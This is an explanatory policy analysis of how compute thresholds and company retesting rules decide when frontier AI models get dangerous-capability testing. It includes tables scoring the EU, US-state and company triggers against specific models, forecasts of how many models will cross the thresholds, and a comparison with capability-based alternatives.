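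Sacks also says the leading models used about 100 times the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times the threshold.

### Companies' rules for retesting

Companies' safety frameworks include how and when they will test for dangerous abilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. At first, several companies timed these tests by multiples of effective compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, required tests after every fourfold increase, including during training, and every three months to cover improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

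The company found this testing schedule hard to keep. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests to six months. It also dropped a rule that tests should leave a buffer equal to a sixfold rise in effective compute, because nobody could say with confidence how large the buffer needed to be.

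The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* measured effective compute by how much the pretrained model improved on relevant tasks, so the fourfold rule left out gains from post-training. Because Anthropic had no measure of those gains, it covered them with the six-month limit.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, showed a weakness in the rule. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, it solved 64% of the problems on an internal test of realistic programming work, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best model. It also scored higher than Opus on every standard benchmark of reasoning, science and coding in the comparison. Yet Anthropic judged that it fell short of a fourfold rise and did not need the full set of tests.

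Anthropic still tested whether the model could help with weapons or hacking, or work autonomously, and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ran its own tests. The model stayed below Anthropic's warning levels, so the gap in the rule did no harm. But a model upgrade too small to require full testing had raised success on difficult programming tasks by two-thirds.

Post-training may explain part of the gain, but the base model had improved too. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's pretraining loss fell from 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four months, almost as much as in the 11 months before Claude 3 Opus. Loss then stayed flat until Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so a rule based only on pretraining would not have gone off for that model. The six-month limit would have required a full test by then, though.

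OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar rules. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every twofold rise in effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test at every sixfold rise and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. By the conversion used earlier, twofold, fourfold and sixfold rises correspond to gains of about 3, 6 and 7.5 points on the Epoch index. Effective compute grew 25-fold a year before 2026. At that rate, OpenAI's trigger would have gone off about every two and a half months, Anthropic's every five and Google DeepMind's every seven.

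All three companies have since dropped the multiples. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind promised to test its most powerful models regularly and to run extra tests on any that might be far more capable than earlier ones. Two months later, OpenAI extended its framework to every frontier model it planned to release and to updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes.

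The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has no compute trigger for testing. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. For models used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that a model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Anthropic bases these judgements on capability. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) noted that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's frontier, because its Opus and Mythos models were stronger.

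The policy still uses effective compute to define dangerously fast research. If effective compute would grow ninefold in a year without AI's help, 81-fold growth in that year counts as double the pace.

The reporting interval is long for a company improving its models at Anthropic's 2026 pace. Between June and November, its best model gained the equivalent of nearly three fourfold steps. All of that gain could fall between two risk reports. Only the extra analyses would then cover it, and those depend on the company's own view of what counts as a significant gain.

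### Scoring the triggers

In the table below, a model "mattered" if it led its rivals in general ability at release or brought a marked rise in a dangerous ability. The table scores the EU and state thresholds as if they had always applied, and the US order only for the 15 months it was in force. The word in brackets shows how firm an entry is. "Published" means the developer disclosed the figure or result, "estimate" means an outside calculation, and "guess" means an inference from prices, model names or similar models.

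| Trigger | Covered, and mattered | Covered, but mattered little | Missed, though it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 (estimates); Claude Mythos Preview (guess) | Llama 3.1 405B (published); GPT-4.5 (guess) | None known |
| California and New York, 10^26 | Claude Mythos Preview (guess) | GPT-4.5 (guess) | GPT-5 (estimate); Claude Opus 4.6 (guess) |
| US order, 10^26 | None known | None known | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 (estimates) |
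| US order, 10^23 for biology | None known | xTrimoPGLM (estimate) | None known |
| Anthropic's fourfold rule | Claude Opus 4 (guess) | None known | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (published) |

Only two entries rest on the developer's disclosure. Some of the others could easily change columns. If GPT-5's true compute were about one and a half times Epoch's estimate, it would be above the state threshold. If Nesov's guess for models of the Mythos class were more than three times the true figure, Mythos Preview would have been below the state threshold too. Anthropic says outsiders usually overestimate its compute.

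Claude Opus 4 is missing from the state row because Epoch's estimate of its training compute is above the threshold and Nesov's is below it. Yet Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards as a precaution, according to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*.

The EU's threshold has missed no known leader. The notable models below it, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5, were followers. But the threshold gave almost no information about when dangerous capability would arrive. OpenAI probably passed it with GPT-4 in March 2023, three years before Mythos Preview, and nearly every leading model since then has been above it.

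The 10^26 threshold covers fewer models but doesn't flag them in order of capability. GPT-4.5 would have triggered it in February 2025, when the stronger o1 was already on sale, but GPT-5 would not have triggered it six months later.

The US order's general threshold of 10^26 FLOP seems never to have applied to a released model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that the largest model of 2024 used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in training and cites a count of only two public models above 10^26 FLOP by April 2025, after the order was revoked. Companies may still have filed confidential reports under the order about planned training runs.

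### How many models will be above the thresholds

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They started with the world's AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They got this rate by averaging a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold growth with the 6.3-fold growth in the historical data, giving the forecast three times the weight. They assumed that 40% of the compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

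They then split the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, a group of models ten times larger received between 8 and 12.6 times as much compute in total, so about 90% of each year's training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The last input is the share that goes to the single largest model, which they varied between 5% and 50%. A small share means that many developers can afford runs of that size. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different inputs. These are the median forecasts, with 90% intervals for the final year:

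| Year | Total above 10^25 | Total above 10^26 | New that year within tenfold of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP for the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch had found. The counts for 2020 to 2023 also fell within its 90% intervals, but that is a weak check because the researchers had fitted the method to data from those years.

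The forecast probably undercounts models overall, because the database includes only notable ones and leaves out versions modified by other companies. It may overcount models covered by EU law, since some developers will not offer theirs in Europe. It also assumes that the largest runs keep growing with total compute. If other companies, like Anthropic, keep most of their models below 10^26 FLOP, the counts in the 10^26 column will be too high. Those in the 10^25 column might then be too low, because the same compute could train more medium-sized models.

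By the median forecast, developers will release 48 new models above the EU threshold in 2028. Anthropic's old policy allowed about a month for a full round of tests. At a month per model, testing them all would take four teams working all year, or about nine at the top of the forecast range. Governments could pay for that many teams, but the teams would spend most of their time on models well behind the leaders. If exactly one of the 165 models were the first to reach a dangerous capability, a model known only to be above the threshold would have a 0.6% chance of being that one, which is too low to justify an expensive precaution.

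Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could either lighten the duties for less risky models and hire more staff, or apply the rules to fewer models. Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to plan for changing the metric as well as the threshold.

### Other ways to set a threshold

Kumar and Manning also examine thresholds set relative to the training compute of the largest model so far. Covering every new model within a factor of ten of that compute would keep a regulator's workload steady at about 15 new models a year (90% interval: 6 to 35). A factor of about three would cover six to eight a year.

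The next table applies six designs to five models from 2025 and 2026. It uses the same estimates as before, plus about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, the largest model when GPT-5 came out. The loss rule goes off when a company's base model has a lower loss than all its earlier ones. The capability rule covers any model within 14 points of the best on the Epoch index, a gap equal to about a year of progress.

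| Design | DeepSeek-R1, Jan 2025 | GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | GPT-5, Aug 2025 | Kimi K2.5, Jan 2026 | Mythos Preview, Apr 2026 | Earliest signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Before training |
| Fixed at 10^26 | No | Yes | No | No | Probably | Before training |
| Within tenfold of the largest | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Before training |
| Within threefold of the largest | No | Yes | No | No | Probably | Before training |
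| Record low loss | Unknown | Yes | No | Unknown | Probably | End of pretraining |
| Within 14 points of the best | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | After post-training |

R1 fell just below the threshold set by the tenfold rule. Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, was the largest model until early 2025, so the threshold was a tenth of that, 5 × 10^24, and R1 used about 4 × 10^24. GPT-4.5 then raised the threshold for every other developer to about 2 × 10^25, and Grok 4 raised it to 3.3 × 10^25. To apply the rule, a regulator would also need to know the compute of the largest model, the figure companies most want to hide.

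A relative threshold, which rises with the largest training run, also moves in the wrong direction for early warning. The compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, while the largest runs grow about 4.2-fold. Suppose today's best model is also the largest and is the first to reach a dangerous capability. If the threshold were fixed at a tenth of that model's compute, an equally dangerous model could fall below it after about 15 months. If the threshold stayed at a tenth of the largest run as runs grew, this could happen in less than nine months. Relative thresholds suit a regulator who wants to follow the leading developers better than one who wants to track a particular danger as it spreads.

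The capability rule is the only one that includes all five models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.5, at 148.2, was only about six points behind. But a capability score isn't available before training, so a law could use compute for early notice and a capability score to include models the compute threshold missed. Epoch AI suggests a similar combination of compute, automated benchmarks and expert testing.

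Anthropic's published figures can be used to try out a combined trigger at one company. Suppose Anthropic had to run full tests whenever its pretraining loss had fallen by 0.01, or its capability index had risen by five points, since the last model it fully tested. The starting point is Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, with a loss of 0.250 and an index score of 169.9. Fable 5.1, released in August, would not have set off the trigger, because it gained only 4.7 points. An unreleased model from the same month, with a loss of 0.238 and a score of 175.8, would have met both conditions. Another unreleased model, in September, would have set off the trigger again with a score of 181.8.

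The strongest model, from November, would not have triggered a full test. It scored 186.3, only 4.5 points above the September model, and its loss had fallen by 0.006. A four-point limit would have required a full test of it, but also of Fable 5.1 in August.
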